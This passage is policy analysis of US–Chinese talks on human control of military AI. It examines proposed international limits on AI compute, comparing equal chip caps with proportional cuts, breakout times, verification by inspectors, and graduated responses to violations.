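The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred term.) Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account says AI should stay under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. The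 agreement is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which kept decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control, but it is no easier to verify. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. In a speech in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said AI needed watching. That same week, his administration tightened its restrictions on chips and rented computing power.

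Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the next dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in December, for the fourth time that year.

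### Equal caps or proportional cuts

Trump estimated the American lead over China in AI at a year to a year and a half, about twice Epoch AI's average estimate of seven months. By either estimate, the United States would start ahead, and the form of the limit would matter as much as its size.

The table compares a hypothetical leader with 10 million H100-equivalents and a follower with 2 million. It shows what each would keep, and how long each would need for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP if it broke out and could link all its chips.

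| Rule | Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Leader's breakout time | Follower's breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 10 million | 2 million | 1.4 days | 7 days |
| Each cuts by half | 5 million | 1 million | 3 days | 14 days |
| Equal cap of 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 14 days | 14 days |
| Equal cap of 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | About a year | About a year |

A proportional cut would leave the leader five times as strong as the follower and able to break out of the agreement five times as fast, even though it looks fair because both give up the same share. The follower might accept this disadvantage for a while, as Japan accepted its lower battleship tonnage until 1934.

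An equal cap of 1 million chips would require the leader to give up 90% of its chips and the follower 50%. With a cap of 40,000, those figures would be 99.6% and 98%. The lower cap is easier to defend as equal treatment because the percentages are closer, though the leader would still give up about five times as many chips. Neither government is close to considering cuts of that size.

A ceiling on the size of training runs causes a different argument, even though it is the same for everyone. The leading country may complain that it would have to stand still while the follower trained up to the ceiling. The follower may complain that the leading country would keep its better models and its knowledge of how to make them, and both could be right. In one possible trade, the follower would accept inspection in exchange for chips that run only approved models, and the leading country would keep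 its existing commercial models. But China might not value the chips much. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200s they could legally buy, because China was trying to build its own chips.

### Other countries

The US–Chinese coalition in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would need the main supplier countries (the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) and any country where a developer could rent a large cluster. A small group is easier to negotiate with, but countries left out may see the arrangement as two powers dividing up the technology. Working through the UN, as China prefers, would address that complaint but take longer, and it conflicts with Trump's hostility to global regulation.

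Other countries could also help reduce the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party might inspect a site and report only whether its owner had complied. Both rivals would have to trust the inspectors to be neutral and keep secrets, and the CIA's history in Iraq gives them reason to worry. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification skills together, which would at least increase the number of qualified inspectors.

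### Responses to a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home and how they would respond to a violation. One difficulty in responding is timing, because sanctions usually take months to agree on and longer to hurt, while 100,000 hidden chips could repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in about five months.

An agreement could therefore fix a series of responses in advance. For example, if inspectors couldn't account for 2% of a site's work, the owner might have three days to explain through the warning channel, and inspectors could then spend ten days re-running more of its records. If the gap remained, the owner would switch off enough chips to match it. If the owner refused, the other side could suspend its next cut and hold back chips or materials it had promised. It could restore an equal amount of its own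 capacity only after taking those steps, and leave the agreement only as a last resort.

The early stages of a response matter because alarms are sometimes wrong. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that inspectors may miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. Real sensors can miss cheating and raise false alarms, so a response that began with sanctions would eventually punish an honest state because of a sensor error.

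Economic responses are safer than restoring capacity, because restoring capacity could lead to a second dangerous model. China produces minerals that chipmakers need, and the United States controls advanced chips, so each could hurt the other quickly without using force.

Both governments already use these tools in other disputes, though, which makes them less useful for enforcing an AI agreement. China has suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 January 2027, and the wider trade truce ends on 10 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. A threat to cut off trade does little to deter violations if the trade may stop anyway. The two governments would have to make access to some chips, minerals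 or markets depend only on compliance with the AI agreement, and not on tariff disputes.
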